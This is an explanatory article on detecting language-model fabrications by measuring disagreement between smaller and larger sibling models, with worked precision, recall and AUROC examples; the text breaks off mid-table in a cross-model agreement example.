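# Using disagreement between sibling models of different sizes to detect fabrication

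## What is compared, and what is the check meant to catch?

Large language models sometimes answer a question with a fluent statement that is false. Developers usually release these models in families, with smaller and larger versions of similar design. A simple test for invented answers is to ask two sizes from the same family the same question and treat disagreement as a warning. The model whose answer is being tested is the target, and the second model is the checker (many papers call it the verifier). The checker can write its own answer for comparison, or it can read the target's answer and assign a probability to each piece of it. The second method takes only a prefill, a single pass over the text in which the model writes nothing.

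### Where siblings come from

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often three or four characters long, though common words get their own token. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, appends it, and repeats the process, without looking up any facts. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it. A setting called temperature controls how the program picks. At temperature zero, it always takes the most likely token. Raising the temperature makes it pick less likely tokens more often, so one question can produce several different answers.

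The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's size is its number of parameters. Sibling models are models of different sizes from one developer's family. They share most of their design and training data, and usually their tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current example, a family of four ordinary models with 2.3, 4.5, 12 and 31 billion parameters and a fifth with 26 billion that uses only 3.8 billion of them at a time. All five have the same tokenizer with 262,000 entries, so the largest can score the exact tokens that the smallest wrote. However, the developers trained the 12-billion model from scratch on a new design, without the separate components its siblings use to take in images and sound. The models also differ considerably in ability. On MMLU Pro,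 a hard multiple-choice exam, the 31-billion model scores 85.2% and the 2.3-billion model 60.0%.

The most direct way to make siblings is to train each size separately on the same text, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020. Another way is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Google pre-trained the Gemma 3 family this way, according to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), and Google DeepMind says it pre-trained Gemma 4 similarly. Developers can also prune a large model by cutting out the layers and dimensions that contribute least. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) recommends training only the largest member of a family and making the rest by alternately pruning and distilling.

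The French company Mistral did something close to that for the models in *Ministral 3* (2026). It started from a finished model with 24 billion parameters, pruned it to 14 billion, and trained the result to match the parent's output probabilities. It then pruned the 14-billion model to 8 billion and the 8-billion model to 3 billion, each time with the original parent as teacher. At least in this family, the smaller models mainly lose factual knowledge. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy falls from 79.3% for the parent to 74.9%, 68.1% and 59.2% for the three descendants. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the smallest descendant scores higher than the parent, 60.1% to 55.8%.

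### Fabrication and other ways of being wrong

A fabrication is a fluent false statement that a model produces in place of knowledge it lacks. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

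Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model with only that training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline such questions. But most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score.

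Confabulation is a common synonym for fabrication, but two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal, define it in conflicting ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, their model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the word for nearly the opposite: a confident answer that stays wrong through every rewording of the question and every temperature they try. If some rewording or temperature produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, which is how they would classify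 the wrong answer about sotorasib.

False answers also have causes other than missing knowledge, and comparing siblings catches some of these more readily than others. A model may repeat a falsehood from its training text, such as a popular misconception. Siblings trained on the same text may well share it, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. A model may also make a reasoning error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the correct answer is 1. Two siblings could easily disagree on that question, but the disagreement would reflect their skill at counting letters rather than a gap in their knowledge of the world.

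A model can also depart from a document that the user supplied, as when a summary contains a figure that isn't in the original. Researchers classify this as a failure of faithfulness, not factuality. A second model can't reliably detect it unless it reads the document too, because two models can agree on a true fact that isn't in the document.

Published taxonomies don't always separate these causes. *OnionEval* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) adopts a common scheme that sorts errors by whether they conflict with the user's input, the model's own earlier text, or established fact. Fabrications and popular misconceptions both fall into the last group.

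### What the benchmarks count

In most detection experiments, researchers mark the target model's answers to questions with known answers as right or wrong, then measure how well the detector's score predicts those marks. They don't distinguish errors by cause. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. How much a result bears on fabrication therefore depends heavily on the questions.

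| Benchmark | What it asks | What a wrong answer usually means |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, without documents | Trivia questions with short free answers | A missing or confused fact |
| TriviaQA, with documents | The same questions, with a text to read | A misreading of the text |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions, each with a single right answer | A missing or confused fact; refusals get a separate mark |
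| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | A missing fact, bad reasoning or an unlucky guess |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems in words | A slip in reasoning or calculation |

Farquhar and colleagues count every wrong answer in their tests, including errors learned from training data that their method cannot catch, so they describe their results as a lower bound. They also withheld the reference passages that accompany some of their datasets, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages. Scores on SimpleQA, or on TriviaQA without documents, are fair evidence about fabrication, though they also count other kinds of error, while scores on GSM8K mostly measure arithmetic.

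### Asking the same model again

The obvious way to test an answer without a second model is to ask the first one the same question several times and see how far its answers agree. This agreement is called self-consistency. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) explains why it should help. If a model has learned the answer, the probability should concentrate on it. If it hasn't, the probability spreads over many answers that only sound plausible, as with Kalai's three birthdays.

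Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, puts a number on the spread. The program draws ten answers at temperature 1 and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each logically implies the other, which a further language model judges, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. In the simplest version of the method, each group's probability p is its share of the ten answers, and the semantic entropy is

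SE = −Σ p ln p,

summed over the groups. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. Seven for G12C and three for G12D give 0.61, and ten different answers give 2.30. Across 30 combinations of task and model, Farquhar and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.790 for the full method (on this scale 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Entropy over exact wordings, with no grouping by meaning, reached 0.691.

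Some of the remaining errors are false alarms. A question such as "Name a French composer" has many right answers, so repeated answers vary even when the model has learned plenty of composers. Statisticians call that variation aleatoric uncertainty, and they call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic. Only the epistemic kind points to fabrication, and semantic entropy doesn't separate the two. It can also put answers that mean the same thing in different groups. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. Both were right, but the program counted them as different answers and raised the alarm. *SAC3* (2023) describes how ChatGPT answered a question about US senators correctly at temperature zero and then gave several wrong answers at a higher temperature.

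Semantic entropy fails more seriously when a model gives the same false answer every time, because the entropy is then zero, just as it is for a fact that the model has learned well. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They count an error as self-consistent only if the answer at temperature zero and fifteen further samples all carry the same false meaning. On such errors semantic entropy performs at about chance level and sometimes below it, and drawing more samples won't help because the samples don't disagree. In a related result, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy scores only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions.

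### DaVinci and Curie

Users of early language models found a workaround for this problem before most of the research existed. Andrew Mayne, who worked at OpenAI in the GPT-3 years, describes it in an undated note, *Cross-Temperature Hallucination Testing for Sanity Checks*. He would ask DaVinci, the largest GPT-3 model, the same question once at a low temperature and once at a high one. In one example, he asked it to describe a Harry Houdini trick involving a trunk. If the model lacked the relevant information, the high-temperature answer was more likely to be made up, and the two answers would differ. The model gave 1969 as the year of the Moon landing at both temperatures, but it often gave two different answers to a trick question about the year of the landing on Mars.

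Sometimes, though, DaVinci gave the same wrong answer at both temperatures. Mayne then put the same question to Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model. OpenAI didn't at first publish the models' sizes. EleutherAI estimated them from benchmark scores at about 175 billion parameters for DaVinci and 6.7 billion for Curie. OpenAI's model index later gave the same figures, as quoted by a user in the forum thread *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?* DaVinci was therefore about 26 times as large as Curie, the sibling model used to check it.

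Mayne says the comparison works because models of different sizes tend to hallucinate differently. Curie's answer might be much less detailed than DaVinci's, or it might be just as long but make different claims. Mayne recommends the comparison as a quick sanity check and adds that it doesn't replace looking at real sources. The note is evidence that the practice existed and seemed useful to an experienced user, but it contains no counts, so we can't tell from it how often Curie's answers differed from ones that were true.

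### Four outcomes for a pair

If a question has one right answer and the two models give different answers, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

When both models are right, they agree, and the check correctly raises no warning. When only the checker is right, the disagreement flags a false answer from the target, which is what the method is meant to catch. When only the target is right, the disagreement is a false alarm. When both are wrong, the check still raises a warning if their answers differ, but it misses the error if they give the same false answer.

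Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, sorted answers into these four groups for several pairs of models. In one non-sibling pair, Llama-3-8B checked OLMo-7B's answers on MMLU. The checker assigned a much lower probability to the target's wording when only the target was wrong than in the other three cases, while the target's own uncertainty was about the same in all four.

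A larger model can be wrong on items that its smaller sibling gets right. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) compared sizes of BERT, an early Google language model, on individual test items and found some that the small version almost always got right and the large one almost always got wrong. Many of those items had faulty labels, but even after a correction for that, more remained than chance would explain.

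The two models' accuracy scores only loosely limit how often each of the four outcomes occurs. On TriviaQA, with the 3-billion-parameter Ministral model as target and its 14-billion-parameter sibling as checker, the target is wrong on 40.8% of the questions and the checker on 25.1%. Even if the target also misses every question the checker misses, only the checker is right on 15.7% of the questions, and the check can catch the target's errors there. The share of questions that both models get wrong could be anywhere from 0% to 25.1%. If the models swap roles, the questions that only the larger one gets right become false alarms.

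### Scoring a detector

A check usually produces a warning score that rises with disagreement, and someone has to choose how high the score must be to count as an alarm. Here are seven made-up answers from a target, in order of score.

| Answer | The target's answer is | What happened in the pair | Warning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | false | only the checker is right | 0.9 |
| B | true | only the target is right | 0.8 |
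| C | false | both wrong, with different answers | 0.7 |
| D | true | both right, in different words | 0.4 |
| E | true | both right | 0.3 |
| F | false | both wrong, with the same answer | 0.2 |
| G | true | both right | 0.1 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are justified, and recall is the share of false answers that set off an alarm. With the alarm threshold at 0.5, the check flags A, B and C. Two of these are false, out of three false answers in total, so precision and recall are both 2/3. A threshold of 0.85 flags only A, which raises precision to 1 and lowers recall to 1/3. To catch F, the shared error, the threshold has to be below 0.2, but then the check flags every answer except G and half of the alarms are unjustified.

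AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the whole ranking without fixing an alarm level. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen true one. Three false and four true answers make twelve pairs of one false and one true answer. Among the false answers, A outscores all four true answers, C outscores three and F outscores one. The false answer therefore scores higher in eight of the twelve pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.67.

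AUROC does not depend on how common false answers are, because it compares one false answer with one true one. Suppose the target had given forty true answers, spread evenly over the same four scores, alongside the same three false ones. The AUROC would still be 0.67, but with the alarm at 0.5 the check would flag ten true answers and two false ones, and precision would fall from 67% to 17%.

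## Why would siblings disagree when one of them is inventing?

A disagreement check is useful only if siblings disagree more often about inventions than about facts. There is a simple argument for expecting this. Two models that have both learned a fact will give the same answer. If the target hasn't learned the fact, many answers remain plausible, and small details of its parameters determine which one it gives. A sibling that has learned the fact will contradict the invention by giving the true answer, and one that hasn't will probably invent a different answer because its parameters are different.

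The argument can fail if there are only a few plausible answers for the missing fact, or if the models' different parameters still lead to the same answer.

### From a missing fact to two different answers

The chance that two random wrong answers match depends on how many wrong answers are possible. Kalai and colleagues point out that there are 364 false birthdays for every true one, so two models that each picked a false date at random would match once in 364 times. A multiple-choice question with four options has three wrong ones, so two random errors would match a third of the time. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match.

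Real guesses cluster on certain answers, which makes matches more likely. If both models draw their false answers independently from the same distribution, the chance of a match is Σq², where q is the probability of each false answer. Suppose half of all false guesses about birthdays fell on 1 January. Two guesses would then match at least a quarter of the time, however many other dates were available.

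At temperature zero, models don't sample randomly, so two models with identical probabilities would fabricate the same answers. The check relies on training having led the siblings to rank different answers highest.

Training seems to produce disagreement even between models of the same size. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* compares many copies of BERT that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. In one test, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Two copies of the same size that shared their general training but used different seeds for the final, task-specific stage disagreed on about 8% of the items, although their overall accuracy differed by only 0.1 points. When the seeds for the general training differed, the copies disagreed on about 11%. On most items, though, the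 copies were either all correct or all incorrect.

Unrelated models can diverge much further when the question is open. Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the title of Kalai's dissertation. They gave three different titles from three different universities, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007. All the titles and years were wrong (the correct year is 2001). Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, compared many models and found that independently trained ones almost never give the same false answer about a rare fact, though models that share parameters quite often do.

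Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. They used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers, so none were siblings. For each model, they measured the gap between how similar its answers were to one another and how similar they were to the other models' answers. Even in the 5% of cases where a model's repeated answers varied least, and self-consistency therefore gives no warning, this gap was significantly larger for false answers than for true ones.

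In the same experiments, disagreement was a better guide to mistakes on datasets where the models tended to get the same questions right (the correlation was 0.72). It was a poor guide on XSum, a summarization task, because a news story has many acceptable summaries, so models diverge whether or not they have made a mistake. Hamidieh and colleagues also deliberately avoided near-copies of the target model because these would disagree with it too rarely, and siblings fall somewhere between near-copies and unrelated models.

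Sibling models that don't know a fact sometimes agree on a wrong answer, which can happen when a famous answer is close to the true one. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes what models in the GPT-3 family did when asked for the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest gave little probability to the right answer to either question. Somewhat larger models put most of their probability on George Washington both times, and only the largest got both right. Two of these mid-sized models would have agreed quite firmly that Washington was the second president, and their agreement could have looked like knowledge.

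### Rare facts and storage capacity

Siblings trained on the same text are exposed to each fact equally often. Their size affects how much they retain, and the effect is greatest for facts that the text rarely repeats.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how often facts occur by counting training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and over 55% when there were 10,000. To check that the documents were the cause, they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents,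 while both versions did badly on questions that had few.

Accuracy also depended on model size. Even on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as its smallest sibling, which has 560 million parameters. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, but so slowly that Kandpal and colleagues estimated a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on them. A larger sibling can therefore recall more rare facts than a smaller one, but still not most of the very rare ones.

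Storage capacity is a partial explanation. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2024) trained models on controlled sets of facts and found that the models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Li estimates that storing a founding year takes about 9 bits, because there are roughly 500 plausible years and 2⁹ is 512. A model with 7 billion parameters could store about 14 billion bits, which by Allen-Zhu's estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

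One reason models of that size still miss ordinary trivia is that they reach 2 bits per parameter only if training repeats each fact about 1,000 times. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) notes in its review of this work that the figure drops to 1 bit with 100 repetitions, and many facts on the web recur less often than that. The parameters also have to hold grammar and reasoning skills. Estimates of the maximum vary, and one is about 3.6 bits per parameter.

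Whatever the exact limit on how many facts a model can memorize, it seems to grow in proportion to the model's size. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found this linear relation in small models with 30 million to 500 million parameters. According to Li, the paper also estimates that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

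Li's own experiment used 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points of accuracy. Release date made no detectable difference, so a recent small model knows about as many of these facts as an old one of the same size. By this rule, DaVinci should have been about 23 points ahead of Curie, and the 14-billion Ministral model should be about 11 points ahead of its 3-billion sibling. (The actual Ministral gap on TriviaQA, a different set of questions, is 15.7 points.)

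A tenfold increase in model size added 7 points on the most familiar facts, 30 points in the fourth tier and only 2 points on the most obscure facts. Siblings therefore disagree mainly about moderately obscure facts, where the larger one often has the answer and the smaller one has to guess. On the most obscure facts, both usually guess, and the check can work only if their guesses differ.

An unrelated checker would lack many of the same facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training collections and found that largely the same facts were common or rare in each, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Replacing a sibling with another developer's model may change the checker's guesses more than it changes which facts the checker has learned.

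A reader can't expect the smaller model's inventions to be any clumsier than its true statements. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) tested language skills separately from recall of facts from memory, and found that language skills depended less on model size. On factual recall, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model scored 0.58 and its 13-billion-parameter sibling scored 0.48.

### A larger sibling as a test of what is knowable

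If size mainly adds knowledge, comparing a smaller model with a larger sibling should show why the smaller one is uncertain. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) built an experiment on this idea in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. A model that is uncertain of the next word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" lacks knowledge, but any model should be uncertain after "Vänern is". If a much larger sibling is confident about the next token, the smaller one's uncertainty is probably epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge.

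They measured uncertainty by entropy. The formula is the same as for semantic entropy, except that p is the probability of each possible next token and the logarithm is base 2, so the result is in bits. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. The sibling pairs were LLaMA 7B with 30B and with 65B, Llama 2 7B with 70B, and Pythia 1.4B with 12B (the numbers are billions of parameters). The main text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so the larger model couldn't have memorized it.

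The procedure, in its basic form, had four steps:

1. Run both siblings over the text and record their entropy at every token.
2. Keep the tokens where the smaller model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits.
3. Label a token as missing knowledge if the larger model's entropy was below 0.2 bits. Label it as inherently open if the larger model's entropy was within 0.1 bits of the smaller one's. Discard the rest.
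4. Train a probe, a small classifier that reads the smaller model's internal activations, to predict the label without access to the larger model.

The researchers also balanced the two labels, overall and after each preceding token, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by learning that periods usually precede open choices.

Linear probes, the simplest kind, reached an AUROC of 0.94 for LLaMA 7B with 30B, 0.93 for LLaMA 7B with 65B, 0.90 for Llama 2 and 0.87 for Pythia. The smaller model's entropy alone gave 0.54 to 0.59. The LLaMA probes trained on Wikipedia scored between 0.79 and 0.88 on computer code, parliamentary proceedings and question-and-answer forums. The Pythia probe did worse on code, at 0.67.

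These scores come from an artificially easy task, because the third step discards every borderline token. With those tokens included, the LLaMA 7B and 65B pair scored between 0.80 and 0.85. Real text, unlike the task, isn't balanced, and on it the method had high precision but low recall in finding tokens that the larger model could correct.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs neither a probe nor a larger model. They took the smaller model's top candidates for the next token, showed it the passage completed with one of them, and then gave it the unfinished passage again. If the model copied the candidate, they took this as a sign that it lacked the information. With LLaMA 7B, the method predicted the larger siblings' confidence with an AUROC of about 0.7. With Pythia, it did no better than the entropy baseline.

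The 0.94 figure measures how well the probes predict whether a larger sibling will be confident, not how well they detect fabrication, since a model can be confidently wrong. The main experiments also used text written by people rather than grading the smaller model's own answers to questions. They do support an earlier step in the argument, that a larger sibling can help separate a smaller one's epistemic uncertainty from its aleatoric uncertainty.

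Ahdritz and colleagues stress that the larger model also has gaps in its knowledge. If neither sibling has learned a date, both have high entropy, and the procedure labels the date as inherently open rather than as an unknown fact. Memorization can cause the opposite error. A larger model that has memorized a passage has low entropy on wording that could reasonably have been different. The researchers tried to build a set of questions whose labels wouldn't depend on a larger model, but they couldn't get it to work before publication. The questions were meant to have one right answer in one direction (who wrote this book?) and several in the other (name a book by this author).

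### Items on which the larger model is worse

So far, the larger sibling has been the one that answers correctly. If it were right whenever the smaller one was, the smaller model could help catch its errors only when both were wrong in different ways.

The BERT experiments mentioned above show that siblings don't quite behave this way. The researchers trained 50 copies at each of five sizes, combining ten seeds for general training with five for the task-specific stage, because a single comparison is misleading. In one comparison, BERT-Large was right and BERT-Base wrong on 7% of the items, and the reverse was true on 4.5%. But two copies of BERT-Base differ on about 8%, so much of the 4.5% could be luck.

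To remove the luck, they averaged each item's accuracy over the copies and counted the items on which the large model did much worse. They then repeated the count with two groups that each contained half the small and half the large copies, so any difference between the groups had to be due to chance. Accuracy dropped by at least 40 points from BERT-Mini, the smallest size, to BERT-Large on 4.22% of the items, compared with 0.35% between the mixed groups. The larger model is therefore reliably worse on about 3.9% of the items, even though it is 10 points better on the task overall. Across three tasks, the estimates ranged from 1% to 4%.

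Faulty labels explain only part of this. The first author checked a sample by hand without knowing which items came from which group. On the sentence task, 66% of the items where BERT-Large did much worse had clearly correct labels, compared with 86% of the others. The researchers found no pattern in the correctly labeled items that BERT-Large got wrong.

The percentages may not carry over to factual questions in modern models, because BERT picks a label instead of writing an answer, and the tasks were about sentence meaning, sentiment and duplicate questions. For a disagreement check, the raw 4.5% is more relevant than a figure with luck subtracted, because the person running the check has one copy of each sibling, and an error that the smaller one catches by luck is still caught.

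Similar losses occur when a developer replaces a model with a newer version. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that updates within a family turn some right answers into wrong ones, and that this happens more often when the two versions are close in overall performance. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth and Qwen3 got it wrong. It also found that the old model's low confidence only partly explains such losses. Both papers compare versions of a model, so they are indirect evidence about models of different sizes.

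Li's smooth curve leaves out cases of this kind. Li sorted questions into tiers using six increasingly capable models, and dropped about 15% of the candidates because a more capable model missed something that a less capable one got right. Li considered such questions probably ambiguous. Judging by the BERT audit, some of them may have been facts that the larger model got wrong.

### A worked example

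Disagreement between two siblings can be a good warning sign for one model and a poor one for the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the larger model is right on 80% of a set of questions and the smaller on 50%. Both are right on 46%, only the larger on 34%, only the smaller on 4%, and neither on 16%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 10% (20% × 50%), but the example assumes 16% because siblings tend to miss the same rare facts. If a quarter of these joint errors coincide, the models give the same false answer on 4% of the questions and different false answers on 12%.

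| What happened | Share of questions | Alarm? | If the larger is the target | If the smaller is the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 46% | No | Correct silence | Correct silence |
| Only the larger right | 34% | Yes | False alarm | Error caught |
| Only the smaller right | 4% | Yes | Error caught | False alarm |
| Both wrong, different answers | 12% | Yes | Error caught | Error caught |
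| Both wrong, same answer | 4% | No | Error missed | Error missed |

The models disagree on 34 + 4 + 12 = 50% of the questions. If the larger model is the target, it is wrong on 4 + 12 = 16 of those 50 points, so precision is 16/50 = 32%. Its errors total 4 + 16 = 20 points, so recall is 16/20 = 80%. If the smaller model is the target, it is wrong on 34 + 12 = 46 of the same 50 points, so precision is 46/50 = 92%. Its errors total 34 + 16 = 50 points, so recall is also 46/50 = 92%.

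For any pair, let *a* be the share of questions that both get right, *t* the share that only the target gets right, *k* the share that only the checker gets right, and *n* the share that neither does. Let *s* be the fraction of joint errors that coincide. Then:

- alarms = t + k + n(1 − s)
- errors caught = k + n(1 − s)
- precision = errors caught / alarms
- recall = errors caught / (k + n)
- error rate when the models agree = ns / (a + ns)

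In the example, the models agree on 46 + 4 = 50% of the questions, and 4/50 = 8% of those shared answers are false.

Now suppose the models give the same false answer in 60% of their joint errors. Shared false answers rise to 0.6 × 16 = 9.6 points, and joint errors with different answers fall to 6.4 points. Alarms drop to 34 + 4 + 6.4 = 44.4 points. For the larger model, the check catches 4 + 6.4 = 10.4 of the 20 points of errors, so recall falls to 52%. For the smaller model, it catches 34 + 6.4 = 40.4 of 50, or 81%. The error rate among agreed answers rises to 9.6/(46 + 9.6), about 17%.

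| Target | Joint errors that coincide | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 25% | 32% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Larger | 60% | 23% | 52% | 0.55 |
| Smaller | 25% | 92% | 92% | 0.92 |
| Smaller | 60% | 91% | 81% | 0.86 |

The AUROC column treats the check as a binary alarm and counts ties as half. When 60% of joint errors coincide, the alarm is barely better than guessing for the larger model, because most of the errors it catches are cases where the two models invent different things. It still works for the smaller model, because most of the errors it catches there are cases where the larger model is right. On yes-or-no questions, where every joint error coincides, the models would disagree on 38% of questions, and the larger model would be wrong on only 4%. It would therefore be wrong in about 11% of disagreements, below its ordinary error rate of 20%, so a disagreement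 would be a reason to trust the larger model more.

The 30-point gap between these two models is wide. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared the smaller and larger models of six providers on 3,076 multiple-choice medical questions and found an average gap of 8.7 points. The gap equals the share of questions that only the larger model gets right minus the share that only the smaller one does, so a narrower gap brings those two shares closer. Suppose the larger model is still right on 80% but the smaller is now right on 71%, with both right on 66%. Then only the larger is right on 14%, only the smaller on 5%, and neither on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer on a quarter of the questions they both miss, precision for the larger model rises from 32% to 54%, while recall stays at about 80%. A closer sibling therefore raises far fewer false alarms about the larger model, as long as it doesn't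 also repeat more of the larger model's inventions.

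## How is disagreement measured from the written answers?

The simplest check takes one answer from each model at temperature zero and flags a possible fabrication if the two differ in meaning. More elaborate versions collect many answers from each model, reword the question, or split a long answer into sentences. All of them need only the text, so they work with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

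### Comparing two answers

Two multiple-choice answers agree if they are the same option, and two arithmetic answers agree if they are the same number. Free-text answers are harder to compare because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Researchers mostly use one of three tools to compare their meanings. An entailment model is a small language model that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether one text implies another. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers can also ask a general-purpose language model whether the two answers agree.

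Entailment checks and embeddings make different mistakes. If one sibling gave the full date of BSkyB's launch and the other gave only the year, a program that requires each answer to imply the other would report a disagreement, because the year doesn't imply the full date. Embeddings tend to miss real disagreements, because two sentences that differ only in a name or a year can have very similar embeddings.

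A single comparison also gives only a yes or no. Every disagreement then has the same warning score, so a user who wants fewer false alarms can't raise the threshold to keep only the most suspicious cases. Collecting several answers from the checker gives a finer scale. If the target's answer conflicts with seven of the checker's ten answers, the warning score is 0.7.

### Rewording the question

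An early method of this kind, *SAC3* (2023), combines a second model with reworded questions. Its main example is the question "Is 3691 a prime number?" The target model answered no, because 3691 is divisible by 7 and 13. It still answered no when the question was repeated, though once it gave the divisors as 7 and 19. When asked whether 3691 can only be divided by 1 and itself, it correctly answered yes. Rewording the question exposed an error that repeating it would have missed, without needing a second model.

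The full method has four steps:

1. Ask a language model for ten questions that mean the same as the original, and discard any that it then judges to have a different meaning.
2. Put the reworded questions to the target, and put both the original and the reworded questions to the checker.
3. Compare each new question and answer with the original question and answer. A match scores 0 and a mismatch scores 1.
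4. Average the mismatches separately for the target and the checker, and add up the averages. The user can give the checker's part more or less weight.

The third step compares questions and answers together because a reworded question can reverse the answer. For example, answering "no" to "Is 3691 divisible by anything else?" agrees with answering "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?"

The researchers tested the method on answers from GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, using Falcon-7B and Guanaco-33B as checkers, neither of which is its sibling. The table shows AUROC on two small sets of questions. One is from HotpotQA, where each question requires combining several facts, and the other is from Natural Questions, where the questions come from real Google searches.

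| Answers compared with the target's original answer | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| The target's repeated answers | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| The target's answers to reworded questions | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Falcon-7B's answers | 0.830 | 0.675 |
| Guanaco-33B's answers | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Reworded questions and Guanaco-33B combined | 0.870 | 0.772 |

On HotpotQA, the better checker added about 7 points to what rewording achieved alone, but on Natural Questions it added nothing. The researchers connect this to the models' abilities, since the checker was better than the target at HotpotQA but the target did about as well on Natural Questions. A user with only one model can therefore get part of the benefit by rewording the question.

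*SAC3* also reports an AUROC of 0.994 when rewording was tested on questions about whether a number is prime, but that test was artificial. Every number was prime, so the right answer was always yes, and a target that tended to say yes to the reworded questions would have produced a near-perfect score.

A checker model can miss false answers when it declines to answer. In another test, the questions asked whether a given state had ever had a US senator who attended a given college, and all the target's answers were false. Rewording the questions caught 97% of the false answers. As checkers, Guanaco-33B caught 46% and Falcon-7B only 21%, because both refused a large share of the questions for lack of information. A refusal neither supports nor contradicts the target's answer, so anyone who runs the check has to decide how to count it.

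### A matrix of agreement

Xue and colleagues compare every answer from one model with every answer from the other. They draw ten answers from each at temperature 1, and an entailment model scores each pair. The 100 scores form a ten-by-ten matrix, and the warning score is

distance = 1 − average of the scores.

Comparing the target's ten answers with one another by the same calculation measures self-consistency. Unlike semantic entropy, this calculation doesn't sort the answers into groups. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists that grouping as a limitation of semantic entropy because it discards partial similarities.

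In one real example, the question was who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)", and the right answer was Chris Rea. The target, Llama-3-70B, usually named Elkie Brooks, who recorded a later cover. The checker, Mixtral-8x7B, came from a different developer and always named Rea. The table below uses the first three answers from each model, with made-up scores to keep the arithmetic simple. Each score shows how strongly the answer on the left implies the answer at the top.

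| Target's answer | Target 1: Brooks | Target 2: Rea | Target 3: Brooks | Checker 1: Rea | Checker 2: Rea | Checker 3: Rea, on a 1978 album |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Brooks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: Rea | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
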